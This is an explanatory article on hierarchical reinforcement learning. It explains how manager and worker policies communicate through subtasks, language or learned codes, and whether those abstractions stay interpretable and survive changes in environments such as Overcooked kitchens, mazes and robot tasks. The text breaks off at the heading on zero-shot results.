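# Human-interpretable abstractions between manager and worker policies in hierarchical learning

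## What are a manager and a worker, and what passes between them?

Hierarchical learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system makes decisions at more than one level. A high-level policy, the manager, decides what to do next, and a low-level policy, the worker, turns that decision into movements. The interface between them is the set of messages that the manager can send to the worker. Each message is an abstraction, which means one label or value that stands for many detailed situations or sequences of actions. The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a cook who reads "cut 4 carrots into slices" in a recipe and needs no advice about the knife, the board or the muscles of the hand.

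Designers can define the interface as a list of named subtasks, use ordinary language, or let the system learn its own interface during training. Game-playing agents, teams of agents and robots now use all three approaches, and researchers have not yet established which works best when circumstances change.

### Overcooked and the basic terms

Much of the work on agents that cooperate with people uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it for this purpose in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry the dish to the serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every timestep a cook can step up, down, left or right, stay still, or "interact" with whatever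 is in front of them, for example to pick up an onion or put it on a counter. Onions and dishes never run out, so the only limit on the score is time, which Carroll and colleagues set at 400 timesteps.

The game has five standard layouts, and they are difficult in different ways:

- Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks keep bumping into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages places each cook nearer to some jobs than to others, so the team does best if each plays to its position.
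- Coordination Ring makes the cooks travel between opposite corners without blocking the way.
- Forced Coordination leaves neither cook able to serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit has a trick that is easy to miss: passing onions across the counter beats carrying them around it.

Agents usually learn the game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning models the game as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (where the cooks stand, what they hold, how full each pot is), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not depend on how the cooks reached the present state. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,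 r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at a later timestep and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a soup that is 50 timesteps away is worth about 12 of its 20 points now. Often the agent sees only part of the state, and its policy then assigns probabilities based on that partial observation.

A flat policy maps observations directly to actions, with no manager above it. In Overcooked, the 20-point reward arrives only after the agent has put three onions in the pot, waited for the soup to cook and delivered it, so a flat learner has difficulty working out which of those steps led to the reward. One remedy is to reward intermediate steps. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) adds a bonus of 3 points for steps such as placing an onion in the pot. Another remedy is to split the policy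 into two levels.

### The two-level loop

The manager receives an observation o and samples a message g from μ(g | o). At each timestep, the worker receives a new observation and samples a primitive action a (a single step or interaction) from π(a | o, g), with g held fixed. After H timesteps, the manager receives the current observation and samples a new message.

The two levels usually learn from different rewards. *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adopts a scheme in which the manager receives the task's actual reward, summed over the H steps after its message. The worker receives an internal reward for reaching the subgoal, the intermediate outcome that the manager asked for. If H is 10, the manager makes 40 decisions in a 400-step game of Overcooked instead of 400. The worker can learn to fetch onions competently long before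 the team has delivered any soup.

How often the manager chooses a subtask is a design decision. In HA², an Overcooked agent from *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025), the manager picks a subtask at every timestep, so H is 1. In the robot system *τ0-VLA* (2026), the worker carries out a short run of actions before the manager reconsiders the subtask. Committing to a subtask for longer saves computation but makes the agent slower to react to unexpected events. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) discusses this trade-off.

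Many robots learn by imitation, without any reward. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy built on a model that already handles images and text, and engineers commonly train it to reproduce the actions of human demonstrators. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes the hierarchical version in the same two steps as above. A high-level policy takes the task and the observation and outputs g, and a low-level policy acts on g and the observation. The two levels also don't need separate networks. The robot model π0.5 writes out the next subtask as text and then produces the actions for it, all within one network, as Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. Klissarov and colleagues hold that a system is hierarchical because of how it defines and learns behaviour, and that its architecture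 is secondary, so on their view π0.5 still has a manager and a worker.

### Feudal learning and options

The term "manager" goes back to Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* in the early 1990s. They divided a maze into quarters, divided each quarter the same way, and assigned a manager to every region. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy could give the level below it five commands: go north, south, east or west, or search for the goal within the current region.

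The hierarchy followed two principles, reward hiding and information hiding. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards its subordinate only for carrying out the command, even if the command was a mistake or the subordinate reached the goal by disobeying it. Under information hiding, each level observes the maze only at its own resolution and has no access to the orders its manager received or the choices its subordinate makes.

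In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system at first learned more slowly than flat learning, because it wasted many moves on commands that the lower levels could not yet carry out. Later it learned much faster, because it could explore in large steps. The same pattern appeared after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune either method, so the size of the advantage is less reliable than the fact that there was one. The hierarchy also led to a worse choice at one spot near the barrier, where the system went north although south was better, purely because of where the boundaries between regions fell.

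The subordinates in this maze had to learn from reward what to do when given each command. A person can read the label "north", but for the subordinate the command's meaning was only the difference it made to its choices. Feudal networks, a neural version from 2017, replaced compass directions with directions in a space that the system learns for itself.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, supplied the other founding idea, the option. An option is a course of action with three parts: a policy, a set of states in which the agent may start it, and a condition for ending it. In their example of opening a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option can start wherever there is a door, and it ends when the door is open. A "policy over options" acts as the manager by choosing which option to run. It chooses again when that option ends,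 rather than after a fixed interval H.

Feudal commands and options seem different because a feudal command is an extra input to a worker, while an option may have its own policy. Klissarov and colleagues express both in the same form, π(a | o, g), by giving each option an identifier and letting one shared policy take the identifier as input. They also describe how a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors only in the usual way will fail at a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle, although a flat policy, which chooses every movement itself, could have found that solution.

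### Kinds of message

Almost anything can serve as g. The main kinds in use are these.

- A skill index is a bare number that picks one behaviour from a finite stock, as when the manager selects option 3 in the classical options framework.
- A named subtask comes from a list that designers wrote in advance. "Place onion in pot" is one of HA²'s.
- A sentence can say anything the manager can phrase. Klissarov and colleagues imagine a robot that gets "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor" instead of a stream of forces at its joints. Hi Robot, a system that Kadam and Parsa review, works this way with real robot arms.
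- An image point or path marks a place or a movement on the camera picture. The manager in HAMSTER, another robot system in their survey, draws a two-dimensional path for the robot's hand, and the worker follows it in three dimensions.
- A goal state describes the situation that the worker should bring about. HIRO, a method from 2018, expresses its goals in the same form as the agent's own observations, so it has no separate code to learn.
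- A latent code is a learned vector or index with no meaning fixed in advance. In the humanoid model GR00T N1, a slow vision-language network passes such features to a fast network that produces the actions.

Kadam and Parsa reserve the word "hierarchical" for robot systems whose intermediate message people can interpret, and call designs like GR00T N1 "dual-system". Both kinds fit the two-level loop, and both can serve the same application. For example, *WayTrace* (2026), which steers a robot through city streets with language commands, lists two other navigation systems that also divide the work between a remote policy and an onboard one, where one system sends waypoints and the other sends latent features.

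### Vocabulary, legibility and faithfulness

The word "interpretable" conflates three properties that an interface can have separately.

Designers can write the manager's vocabulary, or a model can learn it. HA²'s designers wrote its list of subtasks, while Hi Robot takes its words from a model that learned them from human text. GR00T N1's features got their meaning from training, which makes them a learned abstraction. An abstraction is human-aligned if it divides the task as people do, and even a vocabulary chosen by people may not meet that standard. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues argue that human players coordinate at the level of subtasks such as fetching a dish, and they chose HA²'s list to match. An instruction such as "rotate the wrist by four degrees" would be readable but not human-aligned, because cooks don't think in those terms.

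A message is human-interpretable if a person can read its intended meaning without a decoder, and familiar words do not guarantee that. Carroll and colleagues describe a case from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Agents that had trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would have guessed. Hanabi players are equals, not manager and worker, but a familiar word can take on a new meaning between any two policies that learn together.

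Finally, faithfulness is the degree to which the worker's behaviour matches the message. Dayan and Hinton built it into the reward. A worker that learns from demonstrations has no such pressure to follow the message unless the data supply it. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026), the worker's input contains both the overall instruction and the sentence for the current subtask. If the instruction and the camera picture are enough to predict the demonstrator's next move, training does little to make the worker follow the sentence, and an observer who reads it learns little about where the arm will go. Conversely, a worker may respond with complete consistency to a latent code that nobody can interpret.

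Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, notes that researchers developed hierarchical reinforcement learning for performance and generalisation, not explanation. Of the 20 hierarchical works in that survey, 12 focus on interpretability. Saulières chose the 20 works for their relevance to explanation, so the share across the field is presumably lower.

### Kinds of change

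The phrase "a changed environment" is just as imprecise. Zero-shot generalisation means performance in new conditions without further training, and the experiments include at least five kinds of new condition.

From one agent's point of view, its partner is part of the environment, so a new teammate changes the effects of its actions. Researchers call the ability to work with an unfamiliar teammate ad hoc teaming or zero-shot coordination. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained only with copies of themselves played very well with those copies but drastically worse with a model of a human player. Later methods, including HA², target this weakness.

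Experiments do not always test a new kitchen layout, which moves the pots and counters but keeps the recipe, separately from a new teammate. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) generated 6,000 kitchens for its agents, then tested them in five unseen kitchens with a stand-in for a human partner, so its test scores reflect both changes. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested unfamiliar partners and altered kitchens separately. The distinction matters for a two-level system because the two changes can affect different levels. If a pot moves, the manager's command "place onion in pot" is still sensible, but the worker needs a new route. The manager may need to choose a different command if the partner turns out to be slow, even though the worker's routes still work.

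In robotics, instructions, objects and scenes can also be new. A new instruction changes what counts as success, and may require the manager to send a message that the worker has never received. A robot must both recognise a new object and work out how to handle it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that recognising an unfamiliar cup does not tell a robot how to grip it. A new scene can make a robot fail even when every object in it is familiar. Kadam and Parsa cite VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores that fail after small changes to the scene. They also report evidence from π0.5 that handling new objects and handling new scenes are separate abilities. Training data from other robots and other environments mattered for its performance in homes it had never seen. Web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data, and had no statistically significant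 effect on overall success.

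## How do a manager and a worker learn their own abstraction?

If no designer supplies a list of subtasks, the system has to learn both what each message means and when to send it. Researchers have developed several ways to do this inside a single agent since 2016. These methods differ mainly in what they reward the worker for, which largely determines whether a message ends up meaning anything.

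### Options learned from the task reward alone

In *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016), the designer chooses only the number of options. The agent uses the task's reward to learn the policy inside each option, the rule for ending it, and the policy over options, which acts as the manager.

Each option ω has a termination function β(s), the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in state s. To adjust it, the agent compares Q(s, ω), the return it expects from carrying on with ω, with V(s), the return it expects if the manager chooses afresh. The difference is the option's advantage:

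A(s, ω) = Q(s, ω) − V(s)

Training makes an option more likely to end in states where its advantage is negative, meaning that a fresh choice would do better on average, and less likely where it is positive.

Some of the resulting options make sense to a person. In a grid of four rooms, the options tended to end near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways were useful. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, an agent with two options used one to go up and the other to go down.

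But the objective doesn't require options to be like this, and they tend to collapse. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe this collapse as either one option performing the whole task or the manager switching options at every step. Neither reduces the agent's reward, because a single option can be as capable as a flat policy, and single-step decisions are enough to solve any Markov decision process.

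The advantage formula also pushes options towards lasting a single step. If the manager always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q(s, ω). No option can then have an advantage above zero, so training can make options shorter but never longer. Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage, which lets an option continue as long as it is within 0.01 of the best one. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes a related remedy called a deliberation cost, a margin by which a new option must beat the current one before replacing it. Both remedies work, but the designer has to choose the margin.

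More recently, *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the method to mixture-of-experts models, networks that run only some of their components at a time.

### Feudal networks

Vezhnevets and colleagues wanted the manager's messages to refer to something. Their system, FuN, brought Dayan and Hinton's feudal scheme into deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The manager converts its observations into a latent state s, a vector in a space that it learns. Its goal g is the direction in that space in which the worker should move the latent state over the next c steps, where c was 10 in the experiments.

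The measure of success is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If the goal is (1, 0) and the latent state moves by (3, 4), the similarity is 0.6. The manager learns by the rule

∇g_t = A_t ∇cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)

where A_t is the return the agent received minus the return it expected. After a better result than expected, training turns the goal towards the direction in which the latent state actually moved. After a worse one, it turns the goal away.

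The worker's internal reward is

r_t = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), for i from 1 to c

The worker receives a reward equal to the average match between each of the last c goals and the movement since the manager set it. The worker also receives the task's own reward, which relaxes Dayan and Hinton's principle of reward hiding. A version without the task reward learned less well.

Two details of the design keep the goals from becoming meaningless. First, the worker's errors never feed back into the manager's training. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that with this feedback the goals would just be internal variables of one large network, and the version they trained with it performed significantly worse. Second, the worker handles the goal through a linear map with no constant term, so it can't learn to produce the same output whatever the goal is. This guarantees that the goal has some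 influence on the worker's actions, which is weaker than faithfulness.

FuN did best where rewards were far apart, such as in Montezuma's Revenge. It solved that game's first room within 200 million training steps, while a flat agent with a similar number of parameters needed more than 300 million. The best flat agent beat FuN on Alien, Seaquest and Breakout.

To find out what the goals meant, Vezhnevets and colleagues looked for the later moment in the game that best matched each goal's direction. Two of the most frequent matches were a ladder and a key, roughly the places that other researchers had chosen by hand as subgoals. So the learned abstraction was partly human-aligned, at least in that room. But it was not human-interpretable, because the message itself was a list of numbers and the match was found only by analyzing the latent states.

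### HIRO and outdated experience

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses the agent's own observations as the goal space instead of learning one. In its system, HIRO, a goal is a desired change in those observations. Most of the tests used a simulated four-legged "ant", whose goals specify how far its body and joints should move. A person can draw such a goal as a pose, but people don't plan routes through a maze in joint positions, so the goal is readable without being human-aligned.

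The worker's reward is the negative distance to the target, −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖. A fixed rule updates the goal as the ant moves. If the target was five metres ahead and the ant has covered one, the goal becomes four. Because these coordinates have a meaning from the start, the worker can begin learning before the manager has learned which goals to set.

HIRO also addresses a problem with old data. Agents learn from far fewer trials if they store their experience and train on it repeatedly, but in a two-level system the stored experience goes out of date. Suppose early in training the manager sets a goal of five metres forward, and the ant, which can hardly walk, falls over one metre to the left. The agent stores the goal with that outcome. A million steps later the worker can walk well, but the manager still learns from the stored example that a goal of five metres forward gets the ant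 one metre to the left.

Nachum and colleagues keep the stored states, actions and rewards, and replace the goal. They look for the goal g̃ that would make the present worker most likely to take the recorded actions, which means maximising

−½ Σ ‖a_i − π(s_i, g̃_i)‖²

where a_i is a recorded action and π(s_i, g̃_i) is what the worker would do now. The method tries ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually took place, and eight random goals scattered around that change. In the example it would probably choose something close to "one metre left", and the stored example would then be roughly true of the present worker.

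Relabelling made little difference on the easier tasks, where HIRO did quite well without it, but it helped significantly on the two tasks in which the ant has to push a block, either out of its way or into a chasm to make a bridge. Training the worker first and then freezing it also avoids the problem. This worked better than relabelling when the ant only had to gather apples and avoid bombs, but worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed to keep learning as the ant reached new places.

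The same experiments compare given and learned coordinates fairly directly. Nachum and colleagues replaced HIRO's raw goals with a learned representation in the style of FuN and trained both versions for ten million steps, with ten runs each.

| Task | HIRO, goals in raw observations | Same method, FuN-style learned goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Gather (average score) | 3.02 | 0.03 |
| Ant Maze (success rate) | 0.99 | 0.00 |
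| Ant Push (success rate) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Ant Fall (success rate) | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The gap is very large, but I would not generalize from it to all learned abstractions. FuN's code was not available, so Nachum and colleagues rebuilt its components. Their tasks also gave the agent a short list of positions, whereas FuN worked from images, and specifying goals as whole images would be very difficult for a manager. Both versions were trained and tested on the same tasks, so the table shows which one learned but doesn't measure how well either copes with change.

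### How much can a learned representation lose?

Nachum, Gu and two colleagues, who had developed HIRO earlier in 2018, then studied a middle ground between raw observations and a space learned with no constraint. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calculates how much reward an agent can lose because its manager must set goals in a compressed representation.

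Let f be the function that compresses a state into the goal space, and let Ψ(s, g) be the behaviour that the worker produces in state s when it receives goal g. The choice of f affects Ψ, because the worker's reward depends on distances in the compressed space. Some useful behaviours may not correspond to any goal, and the manager then has no way to ask for them. The loss is the largest gap, over all states, between the best policy that can call on any behaviour and the best policy that has to go through Ψ:

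SubOpt(Ψ) = sup_s [V*(s) − V_hier(s)]

In the simplest case, the manager chooses a new goal at every step. Suppose that for every state and action there is some goal that makes the worker produce almost the same next states as that action would. "Almost" means that the two sets of probabilities differ by at most ε in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Then

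SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ Cε, where C = 2γR_max / (1 − γ)²

and R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The worker doesn't need to reproduce the action itself, only its effect. If two different leg movements put the ant in the same place, one message can cover both.

With γ = 0.99, the constant C is 19,800 times R_max, while the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200 times R_max. The bound therefore guarantees something only if ε is below about 1%. When the manager chooses every ten steps, C falls to about 2,070 times R_max and the threshold rises to nearly 10%, but there must then be a suitable goal for every ten-step behaviour, which is a much stronger requirement.

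Nachum and colleagues turn this into a training method. One network compresses states, and another assigns a code to each short sequence of actions. Training pulls that code towards the compressed versions of the states that follow and pushes it away from those of randomly chosen states. The theorem requires the match to hold in the worst case, but training can only improve it on average over stored experience, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a trained system.

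The theorem also assumes a single environment with fixed transition probabilities. If a wall moves, the same goals may lead to different states, and the old value of ε no longer applies. The condition on ε doesn't involve the reward, so if only the target moves, the same representation is still good enough, although the manager has to learn the new task. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee zero-shot generalisation in either case.

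### Rewarding the manager for the worker's success

Early in training, a manager whose goal leads to a poor result can't tell whether the goal was a bad idea or the worker was unable to reach it. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, address this by giving the manager a share in the worker's success. The manager's objective becomes

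η′_m = η_m + λη_w

where η_m is the expected return from the task, η_w is the worker's expected return for reaching its goals, and λ sets how much the second counts. During training, the method treats the goal as a direct connection between the two networks, so the manager learns how a small change to the goal would affect the worker's success. FuN blocks feedback from worker to manager altogether. Here the feedback passes, but it carries information about whether the worker can reach the goal.

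Small values of λ worked best, between 0.005 and 0.02 depending on the task. In Ant Gather, the cooperative system's best return was 4.10, against 3.04 for the same hierarchy with λ at zero. On a simulated highway, where the agent controlled some of the cars and tried to prevent stop-and-go waves, the figures were 4,546 and 3,852. The highway result is less certain because the cooperative system's returns varied by 431 either way. When Kreidieh and colleagues raised λ too far, learning slowed or stopped. A plausible reason is that a manager rewarded mostly for the worker's success gains little from setting difficult goals.

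Cooperation raised the worker's own returns, so its behaviour matched the manager's messages more closely. Part of that improvement comes from the manager adjusting its requests to what the worker can do. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) focuses instead on improving the worker. It argues that researchers have treated the worker as an unintelligent subordinate, and that a more robust worker, one that avoids collisions and doesn't tip over, would help the whole system learn faster.

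### Learned goals that people can partly read

Director, the agent in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022), learns its abstraction from images and can show a person what it is aiming for. It first learns a world model, a network that compresses camera images into latent states and predicts how those states will change. A goal is one of these latent states. There are far too many for the manager to search, so a second network compresses them into short discrete codes. The manager picks a code, the network expands it into a latent state, and the worker tries to reach that state. The worker learned to do this in a wide range of domains without any task reward.

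Because Director's world model can also turn latent states back into images, a researcher can look at a picture of each goal. The goal is still not human-interpretable under the definition used here, since reading it takes a decoder. But the decoder comes with the system, whereas with FuN someone has to reconstruct the meaning afterwards. A goal in Director specifies the whole latent state, though, and the manager can't mark which parts matter. If the picture shows the robot beside a door with a lamp switched on, the viewer can't tell whether the lamp is part of the plan.

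According to *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discrete codes narrowed the manager's search and helped it generalise better.

*Hierarchical Representation Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (Steccanella, Totaro and Jonsson, 2021) gets readable abstractions by dividing the environment into regions. The training objective favours divisions in which consecutive states usually fall in the same region, all regions are about equally common, and each state clearly belongs to one region. The manager's messages are then requests to move from one region to a neighbouring one. In a grid of nine equal rooms, the learned regions matched the rooms almost exactly when the system had at least 200 random walks to learn from. This match depended on the rooms being equal in size, as the objective favours. It broke down when the rooms had unequal sizes,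 although the regions still worked as a basis for planning.

### Tests in changed environments

Few researchers have tested these abstractions after a change. In the three main tests, the agent kept training after the change, so none measures zero-shot generalisation. All three compare a learned hierarchy with flat agents, and none includes a human-written interface. Their results are learning curves, with no number for the size of the advantage.

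Bacon and colleagues moved the target in the four-room grid after 1,000 episodes, from a doorway to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, the option-critic agent recovered faster than two flat learners. Steccanella and colleagues placed the target at three increasing distances in the nine rooms. They kept the options that the agent had learned and reset the manager. With 5 runs per condition, this agent learned faster than one that had to relearn its options, and both learned faster than the flat agents. Some of the flat agents' runs never solved the task within 100,000 iterations. In both tests the walls stayed in place and only the reward changed, the kind of change that the representation bound allows for.

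In the FuN experiment, Vezhnevets and colleagues started with agents trained to repeat each chosen action four times, as Atari agents usually do. They then removed the repetition, made the manager's time horizon four times longer to compensate, and continued training. FuN benefited from its earlier training in every game they tried, while the flat agent benefited only in Ms. Pacman. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that the manager's knowledge of where to go should remain useful even if the agent moves differently. The result fits that argument, but they transferred the manager and worker together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the manager.

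In a more recent paper, *Multi-layer Abstraction for Nested Generation of Options (MANGO) in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Arcudi, Sartor and colleagues (2025) report substantial gains in generalisation and interpretability, a broader claim supported by less evidence. MANGO groups the squares of a frozen lake into blocks, and those blocks into larger ones, much as Dayan and Hinton divided their maze. The messages at each level are up, down, left and right. The agent learns how to carry them out one level at a time, starting from the lowest and freezing each level before training the next.

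The messages are easy to read because Arcudi and colleagues defined the blocks by hand, leaving the automatic discovery of abstractions to future work. During training the map stays fixed while the positions of the agent and the goal vary, and they report no results on unseen maps. On lakes of 16 by 16 squares, MANGO reached a high success rate sooner than Q-learning, a standard flat method, but took longer to level off. With slightly wrong settings it often learned the task only in part or failed completely. If the lowest level had not learned to avoid the holes, every level above it had the same flaw.

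## Why might an abstraction supplied by people survive a change in the environment?

Bacon, Vezhnevets, Steccanella and their colleagues all let their agents keep training after the environment changed. Without further training, an agent depends on its old messages still leading to useful behaviour. This can go wrong even in a very small kitchen.

Imagine a corridor of six cells, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right. A cook starts in cell 4 with an onion and can put it in the pot only while standing in the pot's cell. The pot is in cell 2 throughout training. Then somebody moves it to cell 5, and neither the manager nor the worker learns anything more.

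If the message is a coordinate, the manager has learned to send "2". The cook walks two cells left and finds no pot, because the pot is now three cells away, in cell 5. The worker followed the message correctly and may well be able to reach cell 5 too, but the manager keeps sending "2".

An index that the manager and worker learned together is harder to repair. Suppose message 7 gets the onion into the pot during training, when the pot is in cell 2. Message 7 could mean either "walk to cell 2" or "walk to the pot", because both produced the same movements and the same reward. If the worker learned "walk to cell 2", the cook goes to the wrong place when the pot moves to cell 5, and the manager may have no message for cell 5 because it never needed one in training.

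The message "put onion in pot" still works after the pot moves if some part of the system locates the pot at each step. That part subtracts the cook's cell c from the pot's current cell p and gives the worker the difference, p − c. In training, this was 2 − 4 = −2, or two steps left. With the pot now in cell 5, it is 5 − 4 = +1, so the cook takes one step right and drops the onion in. This fails if the pot was always to the left in training and the worker never learned to walk right.

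| Message | How the worker finds its target | Target after the move | Onion in pot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate "2" | Takes the number as it stands | Cell 2 | No |
| Index 7, tied to cell 2 in training | Follows a learned route | Cell 2 | No |
| "Put onion in pot", with a saved position | Looks up where the pot used to be | Cell 2 | No |
| "Put onion in pot", with the pot located afresh | Uses p − c | Cell 5 | Yes |
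| Index 7, with the pot located afresh | Uses p − c | Cell 5 | Yes |

A person can read three of these five messages, but two of those three fail. Survival depends on whether the system recomputes the mapping from state to abstraction, usually written φ. One version of φ labels the cook "at the pot" when c = 2, and another when c = p. The two agree in every state that occurred in training, so no amount of data from that kitchen can show which is right. A designer knows that pots can move, and so writes c = p. A learner could also learn c = p if it trained in many kitchens, or if its inputs already gave positions relative to the cook.

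The representation bound of Nachum, Gu and colleagues guarantees nothing here. The same problem applies to HA²'s subtasks in altered Overcooked layouts, where a teammate is also in the way.

### The same subtasks in two kinds of coordinates

*Building Portable Options* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this directly. A simulated robot was placed in random worlds made of rooms, each with a locked door, a lock and sometimes a key, and had to get through all of them. The robot's situation could be described in two ways. The first, called problem-space, consisted of the room number, the robot's two coordinates, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The second, called agent-space, consisted of readings from twelve light sensors, three on each side of the robot. Open doors gave off red light, keys on the floor green and locks blue, and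 the readings depended on the distance to the light.

Some agents had options defined in coordinates, and others had options defined in light readings. Both kinds of options were for picking up a key, unlocking a door and walking through it, so a person could name the subtasks equally well for either agent. But the coordinate options were useless in a new world, where there might now be a wall at the same coordinates, and the agent had to relearn them each time. The light-based options carried over. After practice in just one other world, agents with these options learned a new world much faster than those with coordinate options. With more practice, they came close to an agent that was given perfect options in advance.

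The manager still had to learn each new world, so the agent as a whole did not generalise zero-shot. The light-based options barely helped in their first world, because twelve continuous readings are harder to learn from than a short description of one world. Agents with both kinds of option did best. Konidaris and Barto warn that choosing the right agent-space is a difficult design problem.

People chose the sensors and events here, but later work removed part of this human input. James, Rosman and Konidaris (2019), in *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning*, had agents learn a vocabulary of symbols from their own point of view. The symbols transferred to new tasks once the agent had connected them to the details of each task. In *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022), the agent has to make this connection by estimating how each option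 moves it between labelled parts of the new environment, while the general rules stay the same.

### Keeping the task separate from the places

Reward machines make the same separation in the description of the task. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a small set of states with rules for moving between them and for giving rewards. When the task is to deliver coffee to an office, the machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent gets the coffee. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent then reaches the office, and ends the task with no reward if the agent breaks a decoration by stepping on it.

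The reward machine doesn't contain any locations. A separate labelling function, L, examines each step in the environment and returns the events that have just happened, such as "coffee" or "office". If the coffee machine moves to another room, L has to return "coffee" at the new location, but "coffee, then office" still describes the task correctly. The worker also has to find its way to the new location, and the reward machine can't help with that.

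In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues used a planner to write such machines automatically. A person supplies a symbolic model of what each high-level action requires and changes. For each new goal, the planner finds a set of possible plans, and the manager may choose only options that advance one of them. With options trained beforehand, the system found good policies for new goals after very few training steps. Ordinary hierarchical agents with the same options needed up to ten times as many steps to reach comparable results.

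In a robot-arm simulation, readable goals were much less effective without a planner. *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) described goals through relations such as "close" and "holding", which the system computes from the blocks' current positions. A flat policy given these goals brought two blocks together in 10% of attempts and never cleared a desk of three or four blocks. When a planner broke each task into subgoals, the success rate was at least 90% on all eight tasks.

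### Goal-Conditioned Reward Shaping

Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025) combine a planner with a learned worker in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* and test the result zero-shot. Their method, Goal-Conditioned Reward Shaping, is for agents that move continuously in settings where the exact physics is hard to write down but an expert can describe the overall structure.

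The expert provides an abstract model and a mapping φ. The model is a small Markov decision process whose states might be the cells or rooms of a maze, and φ assigns each detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s). The manager is a planner that solves the abstract model, which gives each abstract state z a value V̄(z), the best return available from z according to the model. The next abstract state on the best plan becomes the subgoal. The worker receives the subgoal as an extra input and learns the movements that reach it. If the agent ends up somewhere unexpected, the planner uses φ to find its new abstract state and chooses a subgoal from there.

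To help the worker learn, the method adds a term to the reward r for moving from s to s′:

r′ = r + γV̄(φ(s′)) − V̄(φ(s))

In the corridor with the pot in cell 5, putting the onion in earns a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. Cell 5 is worth 1, cell 4 is worth 0.9 and cell 3 is worth 0.81. A cook in cell 4 receives 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 for stepping right, −0.09 for standing still and −0.171 for stepping left. The worker gets this feedback immediately, without first having to reach the pot by luck.

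An expert's model can be wrong, so it is important that the extra term can't teach the agent to prefer the wrong behaviour in the long run. Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, however poor the abstraction. The reasoning goes back to work on reward shaping by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. Added up over a whole task with the usual discounting, the extra terms are

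Σ γᵗ[γV̄(φ(sₜ₊₁)) − V̄(φ(sₜ))] = −V̄(φ(s₀))

Each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the value of the starting state. (The value at the end of the task counts as zero.) Every policy therefore loses the same amount, and the best policy does not change.

Suppose the expert's model wrongly places the pot in cell 2, which gives cell 4 a value of 0.81. A cook that steps right to the real pot and uses it gets a shaped return of 0.09, while one that walks to cell 2 and waits there gets −0.81. The difference is 0.9, the same as without shaping. The wrong model still slows learning, because the first step towards the real pot now gives a shaped reward of −0.154, while the first step away from it gives 0.

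This proposition is about training, though. In a zero-shot test the agent no longer learns from reward, so the guarantee doesn't protect it from a bad subgoal. Success in a new maze depends on whether φ and the abstract model are right for that maze and whether the worker can carry out the subgoals.

### The zero-shot results

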